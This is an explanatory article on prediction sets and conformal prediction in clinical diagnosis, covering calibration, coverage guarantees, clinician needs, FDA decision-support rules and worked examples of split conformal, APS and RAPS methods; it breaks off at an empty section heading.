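# Prediction sets in clinical AI: when showing several possible diagnoses helps clinicians and when it adds burden

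## What is a prediction set, and how does it differ from a single diagnosis?

A prediction set is a group of labels that a machine-learning system returns for one case instead of a single label. In medicine, the labels are usually diagnoses. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, a conventional system would return one diagnosis, such as "benign mole", while a system that produces prediction sets might return "benign mole or melanoma". The set is larger when the photograph fits several diagnoses and contains only one when it doesn't. Most current work builds these sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known diagnoses to make the sets contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors work better with a set than with a single diagnosis.

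### From an image to a score

The systems in question are classifiers: programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a new case to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has four diagnoses on its list: benign mole, melanoma, keratosis (a harmless scaly growth) and basal cell carcinoma. A photograph enters a neural network as an array of numbers, and the last layer of the network puts out four new numbers, one per diagnosis. These can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then rescales them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

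score of diagnosis i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄)),

where zᵢ is the network's output for diagnosis i. Outputs of 1.6, 1.5, 0 and −0.8 become scores of about 0.46, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.04.

Conventionally, the system then reports only the diagnosis with the highest score. A clinician who sees only "benign mole" cannot tell that melanoma scored almost as high. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, which describes a classifier for bone lesions on X-rays, gives the example of a case scored 48.3% malignant and 44.1% benign. The top label would be "malignant", just as it would be for a lesion scored 99% malignant. A diagnosis can also matter when its score is well below the highest. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a telehealth doctor looking at patients' photographs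 of skin conditions. A moderate probability of a rare but deadly disease might be reason enough to send the patient straight to a specialist.

An obvious fix is to show the score beside the label. This helps if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 75% of cases given a score of 0.75 for a diagnosis turn out to have it. Bellotti and Zhao (2025) illustrate calibration with a weather service in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*. If the service forecasts a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days, rain on 38 of them is about right, but rain on only 20 means its percentages shouldn't be trusted.

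Softmax scores look like probabilities, but the rescaling doesn't ensure that they match observed frequencies. They are often too high, partly because of how networks learn. In training, the correct diagnosis counts as 1 and every other diagnosis as 0, and the usual penalty (cross-entropy) keeps falling as the score for the correct diagnosis approaches 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this pushes scores towards 1.0 without accounting for the cases that the model will get wrong.

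A classifier's confidence scores can become less reliable at a new hospital. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease on 3,662 retinal photographs from an Indian hospital, then applied them unchanged to 1,744 from a French hospital. The scores were close to calibrated on the Indian images, but on the French images they exceeded the actual accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the range. Distribution shift is the term for such a difference between the cases a system was developed or calibrated on and those it is used on. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data, barely helped on the French images.

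Models can also be underconfident. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports a model with a mean confidence of 0.651 and an accuracy of 0.938, so its scores were far too low. This may be because its training method softened the targets. A safer generalisation is that a raw score ranks the diagnoses for a case reasonably well but is a poor guide to how often the top one is right.

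### Two patients and the basic terms

For one patient, the skin-lesion classifier described above gives scores of 0.94 for benign mole, 0.03 for melanoma, 0.02 for keratosis and 0.01 for basal cell carcinoma. For another, it gives the 0.46, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.04 worked out earlier. If the system reports only its top label, both patients get "benign mole".

If the system returns every diagnosis that scores at least 0.30, the first patient's prediction set is {benign mole} and the second's is {benign mole, melanoma}. Set size is the number of labels in the set, so these sets have sizes one and two. A set with one label is called a singleton. If a third patient's scores were all close to 0.25, no diagnosis would reach 0.30 and the system would return an empty set. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual to fit any class.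 With a simple cut-off like this one, an empty set can also mean that the scores are spread too evenly. Some formulations rule out empty sets. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019), for example, defines a prediction as a non-empty set.

Suppose that a biopsy finds melanoma in the second patient. The top label was wrong and the prediction set was right, since a set counts as correct whenever it contains the true diagnosis. Coverage is the share of cases for which this happens. If 900 of 1,000 patients have their true diagnosis in their set, coverage is 90%. The error rate, written α (alpha), is the share of misses that the designer agrees to tolerate, so α = 0.10 corresponds to a coverage target of 90%. In symbols, with C(X) for the set returned for a case X and Y for its true diagnosis, the target is

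P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability, known as marginal coverage, is an average over all cases. It is not guaranteed for any one patient, disease or group, so coverage can be 90% overall but much lower for a rare cancer.

A system could reach 100% coverage by always returning all four diagnoses, but it would be useless. In *Set-valued classification*, a survey of the field, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) treat nearly every method as a way of trading error rate against set size, and find no formulation that is best for all purposes. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* makes the same point about medicine, where a set helps the doctor provided it is small compared with the full list of diagnoses, because then only the remaining candidates need further investigation.

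### Four outputs that are easy to confuse

A clinician could meet the second patient's result in several forms, and some of them look identical on a screen.

A single label with a confidence score would read "benign mole, 46%". The score shows that the diagnosis is uncertain, but not how the other 54% is divided among the alternatives. If the model is poorly calibrated, the score is also unreliable.

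A top-k list gives the k highest-ranked diagnoses, with the same k for every patient. Computer-vision researchers made the format familiar through the ImageNet challenge, which scored image classifiers on whether the right label was among their first five. With k = 2, the second patient's list is benign mole and melanoma, the same as the prediction set. But the first patient also gets both names, although melanoma scored only 0.03. Chzhen and colleagues note that a top-k list controls length exactly but doesn't control the error rate. The designer can measure afterwards how often the lists contain the correct diagnosis, but can adjust that rate only by trying another k.

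A set whose size varies with uncertainty avoids the padding, because easy cases may get one candidate and ambiguous ones more. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* describes a working medical example, which identifies the gene behind an inherited eye disease from retinal scans. Varying the size does not by itself guarantee coverage. The simplest method adds diagnoses in order of score, highest first, until their total reaches the target. For a target of 90%, the first patient's set contains only benign mole (0.94). The second patient's top two diagnoses total only 0.87, so keratosis is added, making three diagnoses instead of the two that the 0.30 cut-off gave. These sets would reach 90% coverage if the scores were perfectly calibrated, but they usually are not, so real coverage can be far from the target. Conformal prediction addresses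 this by computing the cut-off from a calibration set, a batch of held-out cases with known diagnoses.

The fourth output is a differential diagnosis written by a language model. A differential diagnosis is a clinician's working list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnostic reasoning, write lists of up to ten diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. The final diagnosis appeared in 59.1% of the lists. This figure is coverage in the sense of a measured share, but nobody chose it in advance and nothing guarantees it for other lists. A newer model would score differently, and so would AMIE on the patients of an ordinary clinic.

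Researchers can add a guarantee to a language model's list of possible diagnoses, within limits. A classifier scores every diagnosis it covers, so a designer can always widen the set until it includes the right one. A language model writes free text, and the right diagnosis may never appear, however many answers one samples. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed. They sample a fixed number of answers to each of n calibration questions, count the questions with no acceptable answer, and divide by n + 1. If 150 of 999 questions have no acceptable answer, the result is 0.15. No method of selecting among the sampled answers can then guarantee an error rate below about 15%, so a 90% coverage target can't be met. For target error rates above that minimum,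 the team fits a threshold on the calibration questions, and the resulting sets carry a marginal coverage guarantee.

The difficulty goes away when the possible answers are fixed beforehand. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to language models answering multiple-choice medical exam questions, using 30% of each dataset for calibration and a target of 90%. Larger sets went with lower accuracy, as they should if set size measures doubt. But the method needs the model's probability for each option, and the team had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison because the company does not expose those probabilities. In practice, a patient's possible diagnoses are also not limited to four or five listed options.

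### One diagnosis in doubt, or several at once

In almost all work on prediction sets, a set such as {pneumonia, heart failure} means that the patient has one of the two conditions and the system cannot determine which. It can be misread as meaning that the patient has both. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) state in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that every case belongs to exactly one of several classes, and that the set contains the plausible ones.

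Patients who have several conditions at once need multi-label classification, where each case can have any number of true labels. Each condition has its own probability of being present, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1, whereas they add up to exactly 1 when exactly one diagnosis is true. For example, an elderly patient might have a 0.9 probability of heart failure and a 0.8 probability of pneumonia.

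Chzhen and colleagues point out that the training data determine which of these problems a system addresses, and that the data can be misleading. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, but annotators labeled only one. A hospital database that keeps only the main diagnosis for each admission would likewise omit the second disease of a patient who has two. A system trained on it would learn to treat those diseases as mutually exclusive, and a prediction set containing the recorded disease would count as correct even if it missed the other.

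### How a suggestion can mislead

Four more terms describe how clinicians and the system interact. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments in which doctors read images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Anchoring is fixing too early and too heavily on an initial finding. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* gives the example of a clinician who mistakes a tear in the aorta for a heart attack and then cannot adjust to conflicting evidence. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis early, before fully considering the alternatives. Abstention means that the system withholds its prediction and leaves all or part of the case to the clinician.

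Premature closure is hard to observe directly, but Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which opened with a striking but misleading detail. When the detail came first, mean diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students spent about a tenth less time per word on the case. The experimenters had told everyone to work fast and trust first impressions, which probably enlarged the effect. The study did not involve AI, so we can only guess how far a machine's single confident label acts like that misleading detail.

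### A short history

Abstention is the oldest of these ideas. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may refuse to answer for a fixed penalty. Sadinle and colleagues treat a refusal as a prediction set that contains every possible label, and this idea extends naturally to sets of intermediate size. Chzhen and colleagues credit Grycko (1993) with classifiers that return sets, and Ha (1996) with one of the first analyses of how large the sets should be. In Ha's version, the designer sets a penalty λ for each label in the set and minimises the error rate plus the total penalty. The best strategy is then to keep every label whose true probability is at least λ, which is the kind of cut-off rule used for the two patients above. But this rule requires the true probabilities, and the error rate that a given λ will produce is hard to predict.

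Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction during the 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the standard book on it in 2005. The method works with any classifier and lets the user choose the error rate directly. Its only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that shuffling calibration cases and new cases together would not change their joint distribution.

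Medical applications followed slowly. For *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) searched the literature in April 2021 and found only 14 clinical papers, excluding image analysis. One line of work used the records of 6,387 patients admitted with severe abdominal pain to choose among nine possible causes. Most of the research had not involved practising clinicians.

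The method has since spread to tasks such as risk assessment in coronary artery disease, as in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*. Some researchers now tie the sets to what the clinician will do next. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds sets and recommended actions together, aiming to limit severe errors, and tests whether the data can support a stated limit. The data supported an overall limit of 5% in two of its medical-imaging settings. None of the medical-imaging datasets had enough severe cases to support a limit of 1%, even if the method had made no errors.

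## Why return several diagnoses instead of one?

The argument for prediction sets in medicine is mainly about safety. It combines four claims: that a set still includes the true diagnosis when the model's top guess is wrong, that clinicians can judge the model's uncertainty from the size of the set, that a set resembles the way clinicians already reason, and that it leaves the decision with them. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own test.

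### Four claims and how to test them

A prediction set can include the right diagnosis when the classifier's top label is wrong, and this benefit is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the top label is right for 800 of 1,000 patients and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 900. A set nearly always includes the top label, so the sets contain the right diagnosis for about 100 of the 200 patients whose top label is wrong. The clinician still has to pick it from the set. The sets omit the right diagnosis for the other 100 patients, and a clinician who trusts the set may stop looking for it. The benefit shrinks as the classifier improves. If the top label is right for 880 patients, sets with the same 90% coverage contain the right diagnosis for only about 20 of the other 120. A good test would therefore measure whether clinicians make more correct final diagnoses when the top label is wrong,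 without losing accuracy when it is right.

Set size is a useful warning only if larger sets go with more errors. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, built prediction sets for photographs of 114 skin conditions. They compared set size with predictive entropy, a number that is high when a model spreads its scores over many labels. At a 90% coverage target, the rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.82, depending on how they built the sets. But both quantities come from the same model, so a confident mistake would produce both a small set and low entropy. Comparing set size with actual mistakes, as Machcha and colleagues did with exam questions, is more informative. Set size also doesn't reflect how serious the possible diagnoses are. For example, {benign mole, melanoma} is the same size as {benign mole, keratosis}, but only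 the first includes a cancer.

Lu and colleagues argue that prediction sets should fit doctors' intuition because doctors routinely express uncertainty by comparing candidate conditions. But a prediction set only partly resembles a differential diagnosis. A clinician builds a differential from the patient's history, an examination and test results, and may keep an unlikely disease on it because missing that disease would be fatal. A prediction set usually contains every diagnosis that the model scores above a threshold, often based on a single image. The resemblance could mislead clinicians if they assume that the software has considered and excluded every dangerous disease missing from the set. Researchers could test this by asking clinicians what they think a set means.

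A prediction set leaves the decision with the clinician only if it contains more than one diagnosis. The clinician then has to choose, although the software has still selected the options. A set with one diagnosis looks just like a conventional single label and can be wrong, so the format gives no protection against automation bias when the model is confident and mistaken. Trials can measure the effect on automation bias by comparing how often physicians follow wrong advice when shown sets and when shown single labels.

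### What four clinicians wanted

Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system: a neuroradiologist with 20 years' experience in medical imaging, a radiologist with 15, a neurologist with 10 and a clinical fellow with 5. They asked about the clinicians' work and how AI predictions should appear on screen.

The radiologist did not want percentages ("Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%") and preferred a few categories, such as "highly confident" or "uncertain". This favours showing uncertainty coarsely. A prediction set does that, but so does a single diagnosis marked "uncertain", which is closer to what the radiologist described.

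Two of the other answers raise problems for prediction sets. The neuroradiologist and the neurologist suggested that, in some clinical contexts, the system should not show low-confidence predictions at all. Sets are largest in those cases, so these two clinicians might have preferred that the system abstain. The neuroradiologist also said that the right threshold depends on why the patient is having the scan. Checking that everything looks normal calls for a different sensitivity than looking for one particular problem, so a single error rate for all scans may suit neither. The clinical fellow wanted continual monitoring, with dashboards that show results by age and race.

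Four interviews can suggest how people might use prediction sets, but they can't show that the sets help. None of the four interviewees used a prediction set to diagnose patients during the study.

### Ruling a condition out and ruling it in

Lu and colleagues drew two uses from these conversations. One is ruling out a dangerous condition before giving a treatment that would make it worse, and their example is stroke. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug called tPA. In a haemorrhagic stroke, the brain is bleeding and tPA would make it worse, so doctors order a CT scan to rule out a bleed before giving the drug.

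Suppose software scores a patient's scan at 0.90 for ischaemic stroke, 0.07 for haemorrhagic stroke and 0.03 for no stroke, and the set includes every label that scores at least 0.05. The top label alone points towards giving a clot-dissolving drug. The set also contains haemorrhagic stroke, so the software has not ruled out a bleed, and a radiologist should look at the scan before the patient gets the drug. If haemorrhagic stroke had scored 0.01, the set would have omitted it, and the doctor could read the omission as ruling it out.

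How far the doctor can trust that omission depends on how the designer set the coverage target. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients with suspected stroke have a bleed. If the sets contain the right label for all 850 patients without a bleed but for only 50 of the 150 with one, overall coverage is 90%, yet the software has wrongly ruled out 100 bleeds. Overall (marginal) coverage is therefore not enough to justify giving the drug. Lu and colleagues write that a tool for this purpose must put sensitivity, the share of actual bleeds it catches, first, even if that means a lower confidence level.

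The other use is ruling in critical conditions during emergency triage, so that staff treat the sickest patients first and send those with milder conditions home sooner. Suppose three patients arrive with chest pain. One has the set {pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection}, which means a clot in the lung or a tear in the wall of the aorta. Both are emergencies, so this patient goes to the front of the queue whichever is correct. Another has {muscle strain, bruised rib} and can probably wait. The third has {pulmonary embolism, muscle strain}, which leaves an emergency possible but unconfirmed, so a cautious department would treat the patient as urgent until a further test showed which diagnosis was correct.

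The interviewee who raised triage described something closer to ruling disease out. In their example, a doctor oversees 20 emergency patients, and the software picks out 3 who are very unlikely to have any abnormality. The doctor might discharge those 3 after a quick look instead of waiting for a radiologist. Wrongly ruling out disease sends a sick person home, whereas wrongly ruling in a critical condition gives a healthy person priority. Lu and colleagues add that sets suit triage because some conditions are more worrying in combination than alone. However, expressing a combination would need a multi-label system.

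They also scored both uses on the skin photographs, in an experiment that mainly compared skin tones, with the 11 malignant conditions treated as critical. For ruling in, they used only malignant cases and counted a set as correct if it contained the true diagnosis. For ruling out, they used only non-malignant cases and counted a set as correct if it contained no malignant condition. The rule-out score therefore measures how often the software clears harmless lesions, but a patient whose lesion has been cleared would rather know how often such lesions turn out to be cancer. The rule-in score is more relevant to the danger of missed cancer, because a set that contains the patient's cancer has not cleared the lesion.

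### When a doctor has to choose

The main objection to prediction sets is that treatment usually requires one choice. A doctor either gives tPA or doesn't, and the set {ischaemic stroke, haemorrhagic stroke} leaves the doctor with the same question as before the scan, while the patient loses brain tissue during the delay. On this view, a set postpones the decision and leaves doctors to decide the hardest cases without help.

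Returning several diagnoses can be useful because they often share the same next step. To illustrate conformal prediction, Lu and colleagues give a set of three skin conditions: basal cell carcinoma (0.51), squamous cell carcinoma (0.27) and seborrhoeic keratosis (0.13). Only the first two are cancers. A dermatologist who can't exclude cancer would usually take a biopsy, which can tell all three apart, so the set doesn't need to be narrowed first. The top label alone would probably have led to the same biopsy here. The set would make more difference if the keratosis had scored highest, because a clinician shown only that label might have sent the patient home.

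The objection is stronger when the candidates call for different treatments and no quick test separates them. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for a problem of this kind, which uses PET scans and blood markers to predict whether patients with metastatic lung cancer will respond to chemotherapy combined with immunotherapy. The labels are outcomes rather than diagnoses, and a set contains "responder", "non-responder" or both. When it contains both, the screen recommends closer monitoring or more biomarker tests rather than a change in management. The team reasons that an ambiguous set means only that the measurements so far don't settle the question, not that the treatment will fail.

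Only 27 patients had a usable outcome, so one or two patients can shift every result. The team aimed for 80% coverage because, with so few patients, a target of 90% to 95% would have made many more sets ambiguous. Using measurements from before treatment, the best model gave 24 patients a single label, of which 18 were right, and gave the other 3 both labels. The reported accuracies imply that the model's preferred label was right for all 3, so the ambiguous sets flagged no mistakes. The best model that also used measurements from the third week gave 23 patients a single label, again with 18 right, and gave 4 patients both. Its preferred label was wrong for 3 of those 4. A set with both labels was therefore a useful warning only when the model included third-week measurements, and with numbers this small, either result could be due to chance.

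Extra tests did not always improve the prediction. For one patient who went on to respond, the prediction from the PET scan alone included both "responder" and "non-responder". Adding a measure of the diversity of the patient's immune cells narrowed the set to "non-responder", which was wrong. Only the version that used a blood marker from week three gave the right answer. Yaseen and colleagues have not tried the prototype in clinical work, so it isn't known whether oncologists would follow its advice or how much the extra tests would cost them and their patients.

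### Lists and single outputs in US regulation

The idea that a list leaves more to the clinician's judgement also affects how the United States regulates medical software. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version January 29, 2026).

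Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work from the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and certain test results. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, which the FDA interprets as not replacing or directing that person's judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

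Under the FDA's interpretation, a list of diagnostic options meets the criterion on recommendations, whether or not the software ranks them, but one specific diagnosis does not. The agency has argued that users are more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information. It cited a 2004 aeronautics conference paper on time-critical decision systems, which is thin support for a claim about doctors. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a slide presentation by two FDA officials, connects automation bias with urgency and independent review but does not compare single outputs with lists.

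The 2026 revision replaced guidance from September 2022 and softened the treatment of single outputs. A single output still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". According to Faruq and Deoras, under the revision, support for time-critical decisions no longer counts against software under the criterion on recommendations. It still counts against software under the criterion on independent review, since a clinician in an emergency has little time to examine the basis for a suggestion.

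Faruq and Deoras give an example of software whose output is close to a prediction set. It builds a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, then shows several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA would not enforce device requirements for this software, so an output whose length varies with certainty is acceptable in principle. However, none of the four criteria sets a minimum for coverage, so a top-k list with no guarantee could qualify on the same terms. Either kind of output would probably need more than the names of the diagnoses, because the FDA recommends that developers make independent review possible by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies, while avoiding information overload.

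For software that analyses medical images, returning a list instead of one diagnosis doesn't change its status as a device. The FDA counts CT scans, X-rays and dermatology photographs as medical images. In its examples, software that classifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign fails the criteria on images, information and recommendations. Software that produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses from an image meets the criterion on recommendations but fails the other two, so it is a device as well. The new leniency towards single outputs applies only to software that meets all the remaining criteria, which neither product does. Software that distinguishes ischaemic from haemorrhagic stroke on a scan is also a device. Device status does not prohibit a product but puts it under FDA oversight.

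FDA oversight in these cases depends on the software's input. In another of Faruq and Deoras's examples, software uses a radiologist's findings to draft a report with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to review. The FDA would not enforce device requirements for this software. If the same software analysed the image to produce the findings, it would be a device that the agency intends to oversee.

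In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper suggests that there may be a continuum between informing and directing, and contrasts a risk score for a future cardiovascular event with an instruction to seek emergency care, as Arnold & Porter report in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The number of diagnoses on a screen would be a poor guide to where a product falls on that continuum. The set {pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection}, for example, directs an emergency doctor to act at once about as firmly as either diagnosis would alone.

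## How is a set with a coverage guarantee computed?

Conformal prediction replaces an arbitrary cut-off, such as the 0.30 used above for skin lesions, with one computed from a calibration set. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained classifier unchanged. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) implements it in a few lines of code.

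### The algorithm, worked with 99 patients

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier. These form the calibration set.
2. Run the classifier on each of them, and score the case as 1 minus the probability given to its true diagnosis. If a patient had melanoma and the classifier gave melanoma 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that case.
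3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, compute 1 minus the probability for every diagnosis on the list. The prediction set contains each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, a diagnosis enters the set when its probability is at least 0.15. Suppose the classifier gives patient A's four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Only the first enters, so the set is a singleton. Patient B's probabilities are 0.45, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07, so B's set has three diagnoses.

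A minimum probability of 0.15 is compatible with a 90% target because the two numbers measure different things. The minimum is 0.15 because the classifier gave at least that much probability to 90 of the 99 true diagnoses in the calibration cases. With a better classifier, the 90th smallest score might have been 0.60. Only diagnoses with a probability of 0.40 or more would then be included, and B's set would shrink to one diagnosis.

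Lowering α moves the threshold up the sorted list, so each set grows or stays the same. The thresholds in this table are invented, except for the one in the last row, which follows from the formula.

| α | Position in the sorted scores | Threshold | Minimum probability | Size of A's set | Size of B's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80th | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 90th | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 3 |
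| 0.05 | 95th | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99th | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 100th | none | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so every set includes every diagnosis. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). A clinic with 99 calibration cases therefore can't get an informative set at a 99.5% target, however good its classifier is.

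### Why the guarantee holds

The coverage guarantee can be proved mostly by counting. If the new patient's true diagnosis were known, it could be scored in the same way as those of the 99 calibration patients, giving 100 scores in total. Exchangeability means that the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 ranks, it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the true diagnosis passes the test in step 4 and enters the set. The set therefore includes the true diagnosis with probability 90/100, which is the promised coverage.

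The software can build the set before anyone knows the true diagnosis, because step 4 applies the same test to every diagnosis on the list, including the true one.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new patient along with the n calibration cases. With 100 calibration cases, taking the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The formula takes the 91st, which gives coverage of about 90.1%. If no two scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method meets the target without overshooting it by much.

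This argument holds even if the classifier is poor. If its probabilities were random numbers unrelated to the photograph, the threshold would rise until each of the four diagnoses entered 90% of the sets, and the average set would contain 3.6 of the 4. These sets would meet the guarantee but be useless. Bellotti and Zhao judge a conformal predictor by the size of its sets, because the method already fixes how often they contain the correct answer.

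A more accurate classifier can reach the same coverage with smaller sets. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) built sets for nine image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. The most accurate classifier put the right label first for 79.3% of images, and the least accurate did so for 69.4%. With the team's refined method, described below, both reached 90% coverage, but the sets averaged 2.00 labels for the most accurate classifier and 5.05 for the least accurate.

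The argument needs exchangeability, which can fail when a hospital changes its scanner or its patients change. The coverage is also only marginal, meaning that it is an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Coverage can be much lower for some patients than for others, and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that no method can guarantee a chosen coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. Bellotti and Zhao's explanation that a set {B, D} at the 95% level means the patient has disease B or D with 95% probability is therefore stronger than the proof supports.

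### Adaptive sets and their regularised form

The basic method includes or excludes each diagnosis based only on that diagnosis's probability. With a minimum of 0.15, a patient C with probabilities of 0.60, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13 gets a singleton, as A does, even though the classifier has placed 40% of its probability on other diagnoses. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the basic method gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

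Adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Yaniv Romano and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a running total instead. To score a calibration case, the designer ranks its diagnoses from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities, stopping after the true diagnosis. If patient B were a calibration case whose true diagnosis ranked third, the score would be 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.93. The threshold is again the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For a new patient, the software adds diagnoses in order of probability until the running total reaches the threshold.

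APS differs from simply adding diagnoses until their estimated probabilities total 90% because it calibrates the cut-off on held-out cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose sets must contain 93% of the estimated probability to reach 90% coverage on those cases, so the cut-off becomes 93%.

With a threshold of 0.92, A gets two diagnoses because the first reaches only 0.90, and B gets three. C's first three diagnoses total only 0.87, so C gets all four, whereas the basic method gave it one.

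Always including the diagnosis that takes the total past the threshold makes the sets slightly larger than they need to be. An exact version sometimes drops that diagnosis at random. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this version in their experiments, but Angelopoulos and Bates say practitioners usually leave out the randomisation. Leaving it out seems sensible in a clinic, because randomisation could produce different sets for the same scan on two runs.

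APS tends to produce large sets when there are many possible labels. On ImageNet, with the most accurate of the nine classifiers, APS sets averaged 19.7 labels at 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of labels with tiny probabilities, whose order is mostly random. When the true label of a calibration image is far down that tail, the running total is close to 1 when it reaches that label. If there are enough such images, the threshold is also close to 1, and the sets for new images then have to include dozens of these unlikely labels to reach it.

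Their remedy is regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which add a penalty for each label beyond a chosen rank:

score = running total + λ × max(0, rank − k),

where λ is the size of the penalty and k is the last rank that escapes it. The same penalty goes into the calibration scores, so the counting argument still applies and coverage is unaffected. With λ = 0.1 and k = 2, C's scores become 0.60, 0.74, 0.97 and 1.20. If the recomputed threshold is 0.95, C's set stops at three diagnoses.

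| Patient | Probabilities | Basic method | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.18, 0.07 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The penalty hardly matters with four diagnoses, but with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it cut the average set from 19.7 labels to 2.00. Lists of nearly fixed length needed an average of 2.42 labels for the same coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that RAPS with a heavy enough penalty never returns a longer set than the shortest fixed-length list that reaches the target coverage on the calibration cases.

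A heavy penalty can also make coverage uneven across set sizes, which the average size doesn't show. The team grouped the sets from another classifier by size and measured coverage in each group, while overall coverage stayed at 90%. With λ = 1, sets with at most one label contained the correct label 93% of the time, but sets with four or more did so only 83% of the time. Larger sets go with harder images, so a reader would be right to take a large set as a sign of doubt, but that set would also be more likely than usual to omit the correct label. Without any penalty, the pattern reversed, with coverage of 88% for sets with at most one label and 97% for sets with more than 100. So APS did not even out coverage on ImageNet, although it is designed to. Light penalties came closest to doing so. These results suggest checking coverage at each set size before choosing a method.

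### Sixty-three genes for one disease group

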